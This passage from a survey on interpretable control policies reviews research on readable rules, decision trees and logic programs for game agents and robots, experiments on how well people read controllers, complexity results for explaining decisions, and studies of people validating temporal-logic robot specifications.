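A tester could have found the Pong flaw without reading any rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of deep agent on LazyEnemy, a version of Pong in which the enemy's paddle stays still while the ball travels toward the agent. Both paddles stay visible, which makes the test fairer than hiding the enemy, because an agent might fail with an invisible enemy simply because the screen looks unfamiliar.

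| Deep agent | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. The exception, IMPALA, uses a more complex network and was a weaker player to begin with.

These scores leave little doubt that a behavioral test can expose the flaw, but a tester first has to think of changing the enemy. Here, the idea came from reading the SCoBot's rules. But testers have also found similar flaws without the help of readable rules. Delfosse and colleagues describe agents in another game, CoinRun, that had trained on levels with a coin at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still headed for the end of the level.

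Blüml and colleagues also showed that testers can search for such flaws across many games. They modified 17 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, and every kind of agent did worse overall. About 130 people tried 15 of the changes after a short practice on the original game, and their scores rose in 13. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo but can also score by punching monkeys. The PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the researchers removed the monkeys and their coconuts.

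A score of zero shows that something is wrong but not what. The agent may have learned only to punch monkeys, or the emptier screen may have confused it. A tester would need more experiments to tell which, whereas a readable rule can show which object the agent depends on. Readable rules do not prevent such flaws, though. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested, but it was still 20%.

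### Editing the rules

Delfosse and colleagues had to retrain their agent after removing the enemy. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) avoided retraining by editing the policy itself. Their method, INTERPRETER, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and converts the tree into a short Python program that plays the game. In a survey, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated its Pong program easier to interpret than a SCoBot's rules.

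The Pong program contained six tests, and one of them used the enemy's height, `Enemy.y`. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with the ball's height, `Ball.y`, and changed nothing else. The program played normal Pong as well as before, and its score no longer dropped in LazyEnemy. This is strong evidence that the readable test caused the failure.

Editing the rules can also change an agent's goal. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for picking up a diver. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program: if there is a diver, go up. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of games, up from 18.6%.

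People can also make mistakes when they correct an agent. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues used the readable concepts to write an extra reward for staying close to the flags. The agent learned to stop and stay between two flags, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

### Neural networks that become logic programs

Both SCoBots and INTERPRETER fit readable rules to a finished network, and the fit can be poor. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, instead built a network whose parts already behave like logical "and" and "or", so that they could translate it into a logic program. Each input $x_i$ runs from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each unit computes

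$$\hat{y} = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \quad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights $w_i$ are learned, and the setting $\delta$ makes the unit an "and" at 1 or an "or" at −1. For a unit with two inputs, both with weight 6, $\delta = 1$ gives $\beta = 6 - 12 = -6$. When both inputs are true, the sum is $12 - 6 = 6$, and the output is close to 1. When one is false, the sum is $0 - 6 = -6$ and the output is close to −1, so the unit is true only if both inputs are true.

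After training, Baugh and colleagues remove unnecessary connections and round every remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6. A weight of 6 becomes a condition in a rule, −6 becomes a "not" condition, and 0 disappears. For policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, the result is an answer set program, the same kind of logic the Baxter uses. A person can also edit the rules and turn them back into a network.

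Baugh and colleagues tested this in a small simulated corridor, where an agent has to open three doors and reach a goal. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced an agent that could finish, and 25 of those became working logic programs. They then changed the task so the agent had to operate the goal like a door. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed. The edited logic program succeeded in the fewest possible steps, and so did the network made from it, without retraining.

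Rounding the weights is the weak point of the translation. In the one run that failed to translate, three conditions for an action had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Rounding made all three equally important, and the program chose two actions at once. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8% after translation.

The corridor rules are also hard to read on their own. In one edited rule, `action(forward) :- not a_1, a_2`, a neural network invented the conditions `a_1` and `a_2`. Baugh and colleagues use another program to work out what each condition means in terms of the squares the agent sees. That is practical for a three-by-three grid, but a camera image has far more possible patterns.

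### From games to robots

Kohler and colleagues also tried INTERPRETER on simulated robots. Its programs matched the original networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control the legged Walker2d and Hopper. Short programs may therefore be a poor fit for some kinds of movement, and where a program can't control the robot, there is no working policy to edit. Kohler and colleagues report edits only to game-playing programs.

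Rules that choose between whole actions, such as picking up a block, are a better candidate. The Baxter robot planned much better once it had the rules it had been missing, though the software that moved its arm stayed the same. The robot learned those rules itself, but a person could have written them.

An edited rule still depends on the information it receives. Replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` worked because the game's memory held the ball's exact position. The Baxter has to rely on its cameras, so even with correct rules it would sometimes act on false information.

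## Decision trees and neural networks compared by readers and by proof

Most of the people who read rules in the cases described so far had built the systems themselves. To find out whether other people also find rules easier to read than networks, researchers have to give both to the same readers, and few have done so. Two experiments led by researchers at Georgia Tech did this with decision trees and small neural networks. Other researchers have avoided having to recruit readers by measuring controllers on a computer or proving theorems about them.

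### Fifteen readers and a balancing pole

In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three controllers for this task: a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network. A decision list is a chain of rules that each either give the action or pass the case to the next rule. For each controller, participants worked through the calculation by hand to predict the action in five states of the cart and pole. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7.

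The participants rated the tree and the list as clearer and more usable than the network, and they worked through both faster. These differences were all statistically significant despite the small sample. But Silva and colleagues tested only ratings and times and did not report how many predictions were right, so some of the fast answers may have been wrong.

The network was also far simpler than a normal one. Silva and colleagues rounded its weights to two values to spare the participants frustration, and it had no activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. Without them, a network only multiplies and adds, so the participants were in effect comparing a tree with a linear formula. Afterwards they saw the original network, which had its full weights but still no hidden layer, and consistently said they would have given up on it.

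The readable tree was not quite what the training had produced either. Training works by small adjustments, which a strict yes-or-no question does not allow, so Silva and colleagues trained a "soft" tree in which each question gives a probability of "yes":

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(w \cdot x - b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $w$ their weights, $b$ a threshold and $\alpha$ the steepness of the change from "no" to "yes". To make the tree readable, the researchers kept only the input with the largest weight in each question and replaced the probability with a firm "yes" or "no". This can change decisions. Suppose a question has weights 2 and 1, a threshold of 1, and inputs of 0.2 and 3. The weighted sum is 3.4, so the soft question leans strongly to "yes". With the first input alone, the sum is 0.4 and the answer becomes "no".

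The table shows average scores before and after this conversion. Higher scores are better. The wildfire task is to keep two drones above two spreading fires, and the last task is a small battle in the video game StarCraft II.

| Task | Soft tree | Readable tree | Readable list | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 414.4 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88.0 | −78.4 | 87.7 |
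| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −39.8 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 6.6 |

The readable tree lost almost no performance on the cart-pole, the only task in the reading study. It failed on the lunar lander, although the soft tree had done slightly better than the network there. The study therefore compared readability only on a task where readable controllers work well.

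### Trees that drive

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) removed the conversion step in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*. Throughout training, each question in their trees tests one input and has a yes-or-no answer, so the tree that people read is the one that controls the car. Steering and acceleration need exact values, so each leaf holds a short formula instead of a fixed action. One path in their lunar lander tree applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. The leaf at the end of that path sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5.

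These trees performed about as well as networks. In simulated traffic on a ring road with several lanes, the best tree scored 1,281 with 269 parameters. Three networks with 221, 3,266 and 83,458 parameters scored 646, 1,240 and 1,012. Paleja and colleagues report a 33% advantage for the trees, which matches a comparison with the average of the three networks, but the advantage over the best network is about 3%. The researchers also ran a tree on one of 14 small robot cars on a figure-8 track, while a screen highlighted the branches in use. In all these tasks the trees received exact positions and speeds, so no component had to interpret camera images first.

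An extended version of the work, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), added a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, where the car must join the highway, change lanes and leave at the last exit. The table gives the average reward over ten drives and the total number of incidents. The simulator prevents crashes, so a "collision" here means extremely sharp emergency braking.

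| Controller | Parameters | Reward | Collisions | Hard brakes | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 input per formula | 15 | 879 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 inputs | 23 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 input | 33 | 859 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 inputs | 49 | 911 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 input | 69 | 872 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
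| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The best tree drove as safely as the best network and earned slightly more reward. But being easy to read did not guarantee that a tree was safe, since the 33-parameter tree, which a person could read in a minute or two, attempted 30 unsafe lane changes in ten drives.

Paleja and colleagues then ran an online survey in which 34 people calculated the outputs of a decision tree, a neural network and a paragraph of text that stated a tree's rules in words. Each person worked through three sets of inputs per model. Each set required two answers, one for acceleration and one for lane changing, so the top score was six per model.

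People calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's, a difference significant at the 5% level. They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and they rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire. These differences in speed and rating were significant at the 0.1% level. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure, so the advantage does not seem to depend on familiarity with tree diagrams. People did not improve with practice and did best on their first attempt, perhaps because they grew tired or because the first questions involved fewer cars. Showing them a picture of the traffic did not help.

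A person could realistically calculate by hand the output of only the smallest of the three networks trained for the highway, which has 46 parameters. To inspect a VLA with billions of weights, an engineer would instead use software to look for patterns in its activations. Neither experiment compared a tree with that method.

Both experiments measured what Lipton called simulatability, a person's ability to work through the calculation. Neither asked people to judge whether a controller was safe, and someone can calculate a steering command correctly without noticing that it is dangerous. Other researchers have asked people to judge the safety of robot rules written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time.

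### Running time and memory in place of readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and each covers only a few controllers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measurements that a computer can make instead. The time a controller takes to choose one action is a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size of its program in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. These correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability.

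A fair comparison requires every controller to be in the same form. A network normally runs on fast routines that process many numbers at once, and a tree does not, so Kohler and colleagues "unfold" each controller into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. In the mountain-car task, a linear controller normally appears as a single command, `policy.predict(s)`. Unfolding turns it into three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, followed by tests that pick the largest. Without unfolding, controllers of very different sizes got almost the same scores, which contradicts earlier findings that people read small trees more easily than large ones.

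Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 controllers by training simple models to imitate expert networks. The models were linear formulas, ordinary trees, "oblique" trees whose tests combine several inputs, and small networks. Trees ran faster than networks, which fits older studies in which people found trees easier than equations. Measured by program size, though, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. As Lipton had argued, which model was more readable depended on whether the reader wanted to understand one decision or the whole policy.

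The experiments also give evidence on whether readable controllers perform worse. On the lunar lander, simpler controllers did as well as complex ones up to a point. A small network offered the best combination of reward and readability there, and a tree did in Pong. In Seaquest, where the controller receives 180 numbers about the objects on the screen, none of the simple controllers reached the target score. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good controller took to run. This suggests that readable controllers will be hardest to find for robots that have to track many things at once.

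These measurements do not capture what the program means. If someone replaced every descriptive input name in a tree, such as "distance to the car ahead", with a label such as `x17`, the tree's running time would not change and its size would barely change, but people would find it much harder to use. The measurements would also not detect a wrong name. They are a reasonable guide to how much work a reader faces, but they do not test understanding. Kohler and colleagues checked them against earlier user studies rather than testing new readers.

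### Pruning a tree until it fails

If a tree is too large to inspect easily, one remedy is to prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves to imitate expert networks, then removed branches step by step. Their most successful method counts how often the controller visits each branch, removes the least-visited ones and runs the controller again. If the average reward drops too far, the method restores the branches and tries a smaller cut. It also records each accepted cut and its effect, so an inspector can check how the tree was shortened.

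In one step, the cart-pole tree shrank from eight leaves to six with no loss of reward. A lunar lander with continuous engine control gave less tidy results:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

A score of 200 counts as solving this task, so the 32-leaf tree passed while trees about four times its size failed. Some of this difference may be chance, because scores varied widely between landings. On the simulated walking and running robots Walker2d and HalfCheetah, even trees that started with up to 1,024 leaves scored only about half as high as the networks they imitated.

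Pruning a real robot's decision tree by average reward risks removing branches needed in rare emergencies, such as a child running into the road, because a test of ordinary driving might never use them. Ringer and Tokic found that some rarely visited branches were essential, so they check the reward after every cut, but this check can protect only against situations that occur in the test runs. They also say that only studies with people can show whether fewer leaves make a policy easier to understand.

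### Three questions about one decision

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used proofs to compare how quickly the work of explaining a decision grows with the size of different kinds of model. They called one kind more interpretable than another if its decisions are provably easier to explain. To keep the mathematics simple, they used only models whose inputs and outputs are all "yes" or "no".

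Suppose a delivery robot brakes if it detects a person and the person is close, or if it detects a vehicle and the vehicle is approaching. The tree below makes these decisions and has the same structure as an abstract example in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020).

```
Person detected?
├─ no:  Vehicle detected?
│       ├─ no:  drive on
│       └─ yes: Vehicle approaching?
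│               ├─ no:  drive on
│               └─ yes: brake
└─ yes: Person close?
        ├─ yes: brake
        └─ no:  Vehicle detected?
                ├─ no:  drive on
                └─ yes: Vehicle approaching?
                        ├─ no:  drive on
                        └─ yes: brake
```

The robot detects a person who is not close and a vehicle that is approaching, and it brakes. Barceló and colleagues consider three main questions about such a decision:

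- **What is the smallest change to the inputs that would flip the decision?** Here it is one change. If the vehicle were not approaching, the robot would drive on.
- **What is the smallest set of inputs that is enough to guarantee the decision?** Here it has two members: the robot detects a vehicle, and the vehicle is approaching. The robot then brakes whatever the other inputs are.
- **If we fix some inputs and leave the rest open, what share of the possible completions gives the same decision?** Suppose we fix only "vehicle detected". The other three inputs have eight combinations, and the robot brakes in five of them, or 62.5%.

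They also studied an easier version of the sufficient-set question, in which the set is given and the task is only to check it. The table gives their results for three kinds of model. A decision diagram is like a tree except that branches can rejoin, so ordinary trees are a special case. The linear models add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
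|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient set | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count the completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder, because even confirming that a proposed set is sufficient for a network requires solving a coNP-complete problem. #P-complete problems are the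 counting equivalent of NP-complete ones. These comparisons rest on standard but unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

The braking tree shows why the first question is easy to answer for trees. Four of its leaves are labelled "drive on". For each one, we count how many of the robot's current inputs would have to change to reach it. The counts are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the answer is the smallest, 1. A larger tree has more leaves to check, but checking each one stays simple.

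A network has no such list of outcomes. Its units can also compute logical operations. When inputs are 0 or 1, a unit that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it acts as "and", while $\max(0, 1 - x)$ acts as "not". An engineer can combine these units to build any logical puzzle into a network, so a method that always explained networks quickly would also solve those puzzles quickly.

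By this standard, decision diagrams are more interpretable than multilayer networks on every question, which supports the common view. There is no clear winner between trees and linear models, because finding the smallest sufficient set is easier for linear models and counting is easier for trees. Barceló and colleagues also proved that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones, under a further assumption and when the precision of the networks' weights is limited. For example, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

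### When a tree's own path misleads

Finding the shortest explanation of a decision is NP-complete even for ordinary trees, as it is for decision diagrams, so a tree does not automatically provide one. People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out the path to the leaf. For the braking robot, that path has four conditions: the robot detected a person, the person was not close, the robot detected a vehicle, and the vehicle was approaching. The first two are unnecessary.

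The conditions "person detected" and "person not close" also make braking less likely. The robot brakes in 7 of the 16 possible combinations of inputs (44%), but in only 1 of the 4 where both conditions hold (25%). Someone who hears all four conditions on the path might still conclude that the robot braked partly because of the person. The path accurately records what the program checked, but some conditions are there only because of the order in which the tree checks them, much like the age condition in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism.

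Removing any question from the tree would change some decision, so the tree is not badly built. Izza and colleagues proved that the number of unnecessary conditions can grow without limit. If we extend the same pattern to $n$ inputs, some paths list all $n$ when two are enough. They also trained trees on public datasets with standard software and found that most of the trees had paths with unnecessary conditions. In some trees, these paths covered up to 98% of all possible inputs.

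Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found unnecessary conditions in the paths of textbook decision trees, and even in trees that software had optimized to be as small as possible. One textbook tree predicts whether someone will read a message. One of its paths predicts "reads" if the message is short, continues an earlier thread, and has a known author. The tree would also predict "reads" for a short message by a known author in a new thread, so the condition about the thread is unnecessary.

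Software can quickly remove unnecessary conditions from these explanations. It drops one condition at a time, leaving it out if the remaining conditions still rule out every leaf with a different outcome. In the braking example, all four "drive on" leaves require that the robot detects no vehicle or that the vehicle is not approaching. The two conditions about the vehicle rule out all four leaves, so the software can delete the two about the person. The software stops when it cannot remove any more conditions, but the result may not be the smallest sufficient set, because starting with a different condition could lead to a shorter one. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, but this method can run in polynomial time because it does not search for that set. In tests by Izza and colleagues, it took negligible time.

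### From worst cases to real robots

A result such as "NP-complete" concerns the hardest models of a given kind, so it does not determine how hard a particular model is to explain. Counting completions for linear models, for example, is #P-complete in general, but Barceló and colleagues gave a fast method for weights that are small whole numbers, and a good approximation is always feasible. Kohler and colleagues used existing software to check small networks, asking for instance whether a lander near the ground would ever push itself downward. The software proved that some such events could not happen, though it needed far more time as the networks grew.

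The proofs also measure work relative to the size of the model, and a tree may have to be much larger than a network to do the same job. Suppose a controller has 20 yes-or-no inputs and acts whenever an odd number of them are "yes". A network with a few dozen units can do this, but a tree needs more than a million leaves. Inspecting the tree with a method that is fast for its size could take longer than inspecting the network with a slow method.

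The three questions also treat every combination of inputs as possible. For the braking robot, the 16 combinations include some in which the robot detects no person but the person is close. A guarantee that covers these impossible cases may need more conditions than one limited to realistic cases. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the complexity of explanations restricted to inputs that resemble real data. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to groups of models that decide together, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to models that add up a separate score for each input.

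Barceló and colleagues' questions are about single decisions, so they are more useful to users than to certifiers. The closest result for certifiers is Paleja and colleagues' proof that one of their driving trees can be verified in time proportional to its size, whereas the same kind of check is NP-complete for neural networks. But a certifier still has to decide which properties to check.

Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have measured human understanding. The gap between their proofs and what people can understand is widest for robots that work from camera images. Even if a computer could find the smallest set of pixels that guarantees a decision to brake, that set might be hundreds of scattered dots. Finding the smallest set of inputs is useful for the braking tree because its inputs are already facts such as "vehicle approaching". None of these proofs or reading experiments tested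 whether such facts were true.

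## People checking a robot's rules written in temporal logic

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran two experiments on how well people can judge, as a certifier must, whether a robot's rules allow only acceptable behavior. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a kind of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position.

### A formula in words

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on a grid, where $x$ is its column and $y$ its row. An engineer gives it this formula:

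$$F_{[0,30]}(x = 6 \land y = 1) \;\land\; G_{[0,30]}(y \le 5)$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and". $F$ is short for "finally" and requires the condition in brackets to hold at some step in the interval, here 0 to 30. $G$ is short for "globally" and requires the condition to hold at every step. In words, the robot must reach column 6 of row 1 within 30 steps and must always stay in rows 1 to 5.

Nested formulas are harder to read because each interval is counted from the moment its part of the formula applies. In $G_{[0,20]}(\text{pickup} \rightarrow F_{[0,10]}\,\text{deliver})$, every pickup up to step 20 starts its own ten-step deadline for a delivery.

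Engineers call such a formula a specification. It describes a set of plans, and the robot may carry out any of them. Suppose the robot starts in column 1 of row 1, and an opponent in column 3 of the same row catches anything within one square. A robot that goes around the opponent through row 3 satisfies the formula and reaches its goal. A robot that drives straight along row 1 also satisfies the formula, but the opponent catches it. To rule out that plan, the engineer could add $G_{[0,30]}\,\neg(2 \le x \le 4 \land y \le 2)$, where $\neg$ means "not". The robot must then stay off every square within the opponent's reach.

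### Capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it avoids the red players, reaches a flag and brings it home. The participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. They learned the notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. Each time, they chose one of three answers, which the grid example can illustrate:

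| Answer | Meaning | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every plan that satisfies the specification wins | The formula with the added condition |
| Invalid: no plan | No plan can satisfy the specification | The formula with a deadline of 3 steps |
| Invalid: blue can lose | At least one plan satisfies the specification and loses | The original formula |

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Choosing among the three answers at random would score about 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did not know that share, but a certifier who is less accurate than someone who approves everything is not much use. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

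Participants were right significantly more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong significantly more often than right when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to approve whatever specification is shown. They suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the grid example, someone who spots the route through row 3 would answer "valid" and never consider the straight path. For a robot, this error is more dangerous than rejecting valid rules, because the certifier approves rules that permit an accident.

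Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and their accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats. They tended to prefer the English text, even though it did not make them significantly more accurate. Paleja and colleagues had found that people calculate a driving controller's output more accurately from a decision tree than from a neural network, but that task requires following only one path through the tree. Validating a specification requires considering every path and every plan that fits it.

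The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, though all of them were short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were comparable to a paragraph of text at most, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the association was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were only slightly more confident when they were right, so a manager could not have picked out either group's mistakes by asking how sure they were.

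Siu and colleagues also surveyed papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that presented temporal logic as readable, explainable or transparent to people. Three cited social science to support their approach, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. Some published formulas look hard enough to read that a test would have been worthwhile. For example, Siu and colleagues quote one of the form $(\phi_1 \land \phi_2) \lor (\neg\phi_1 \land \phi_3)$, where $\phi_1$ stands for $G_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69)$ and the other two parts are similar.

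### Drawing plans before answering

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, having them look for bad ones might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024) with 55 people and a simpler game, in which a blue robot has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The operators were written as words such as "always" and "eventually", so nobody had to remember what $G$ and $F$ meant.

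A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other participants first had to draw plans on the grid. They needed three plans that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". For some of these participants, software rejected any plan that did not satisfy the specification.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
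| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, even though drawing plans took about twice as long. These scores may be slightly too high, because Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had in effect given up, for example by spending less than a minute per question.

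The increase from 45% to 65% does not show that people got better at the task, because the two experiments differed. The 2024 experiment had two possible answers instead of the three in 2023, and its game had no flag to carry home, but its specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49.

Without checking, 34% of the plans that people drew did not satisfy the specification, so some participants were reasoning about behavior that the rules did not allow. Participants who understood the rules could still answer wrongly. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that satisfied it. These participants had found winning plans that the rules allowed and concluded that the rules were safe. But three winning plans are little evidence that a specification is valid, because it is invalid if it allows even one losing plan.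 One participant handled this well by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught, then checking whether the rules would stop it.

Hurley and colleagues did not find the approval bias again. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. With ten questions per person, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate bias, or having to choose between two answers may have changed how people approached the task. Siu and colleagues found further evidence for the bias when they reanalyzed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), in which students and researchers judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better overall but had more trouble recognizing a mismatch than a match.

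### Objections to the experiments

Most of the participants were beginners, whom a company would not ask to certify a robot. But those with relevant knowledge did only slightly better in 2023, and in 2024 familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference, though only seven participants rated themselves as clearly familiar. Training in logic may also be the wrong kind of training. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand, and they suggest that auditors, whose job is to look for broken rules, might have more useful habits. They also cite Rick Vinter's finding from the 1990s that computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often relied on everyday reasoning instead of logic. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than the type of training did.

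The game is artificial too. Warehouse staff who check a robot's rules know the building and have some idea of what usually goes wrong, while the participants had just learned the game. A mistake cost them 67 cents in the first experiment and two dollars in the second. Real specifications are also much longer, and real goals are vaguer than "win the game". Siu and colleagues do not claim that their percentages apply to real robots.

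Neither experiment included a neural network, which is the most important gap for comparing symbolic and neural robots. A certifier would have to judge a VLA mainly from trial runs, and people might do better or worse at that than at reading STL. The experiments are good evidence that people can't easily validate a robot from its formal rules, but they leave open whether those rules are still easier to inspect than an end-to-end neural network.

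### What a machine can check

Software could have answered every question in both experiments. A model checker is a program that tests whether a system can ever violate a formula, and many model checkers produce an example of any violation they find. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* describes a model checker for STL that handles systems with both continuous movement and sudden switches, and guarantees its answers up to set bounds. Since a computer can search a grid exhaustively for losing plans, there is little reason to have a person do it.

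But a model checker compares one formal description with another, and a person has to supply both. In the grid example, it would find the fatal path along row 1 only if someone had defined winning as reaching the target and never coming within one square of the opponent. If that person left out the opponent, the checker would correctly report that every plan meets the definition of winning, including the path along row 1 where the robot gets caught.

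A machine can verify that a robot's plans satisfy a formula, but only people can validate the formula, because only they know what they want. Hurley and colleagues used "winning" to represent a user's wishes because it gave every question a correct answer that they could score. They acknowledge that this makes their task look like verification. A real wish, such as that the robot should "watch out for nearby cyclists", doesn't come with a formula, and someone has to decide how close is too close. Validation matters for safety. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out.

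Software can still help people validate rules by finding the plans they most need to see. With STL, software can calculate the margin by which a plan satisfies a formula. For "always $y \le 5$", the margin is the smallest value of $5 - y$ over all steps, so a robot that touches row 5 has a margin of 0 and one whose highest row is 2 has a margin of 3. Hurley and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, showing people a varied set of plans with small margins, since these are likely to include some that satisfy the rules but not the user.

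### Training and translation

Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated by late 2026, but researchers have worked on the difficulties they exposed. Several have built training tools. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that teaches LTL, a related notation without numerical time limits. The website generates wrong options that match common misunderstandings. One question concerns a vehicle in which, whenever the engine is on, the headlight must be on at that moment or a later one. In LTL, this is $G(e \rightarrow F h)$. A learner who leaves out the $G$ has written a rule that applies only to the first moment.

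By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common type of error, 29% of the total, was treating a formula as if it contained an extra "always". Prasad and colleagues do not report whether people improved with practice. *Tempus fugit* (2026) describes a computer game with a similar purpose, in which players must read temporal formulas to know when they can cast a spell.

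Other researchers want to spare people the notation altogether. Greenman and colleagues found that people make far more errors when translating English into formulas than when reading formulas, and large language models can now do the translation. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) calls these models the most common approach to the task. The models still make mistakes, and Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) warn that model-written formulas often need extensive validation.

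In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) have software translate each formula back into English for the user to accept or correct. In one of their examples, a user asks for a projector room's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The language model writes $F_{[0,300]}$, which the software translates as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the model replaces $F$ with $G$, which means "at every point". On 500 requirements written by experts, this kind of correction raised the accuracy of strong models from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. The weakest model improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%.

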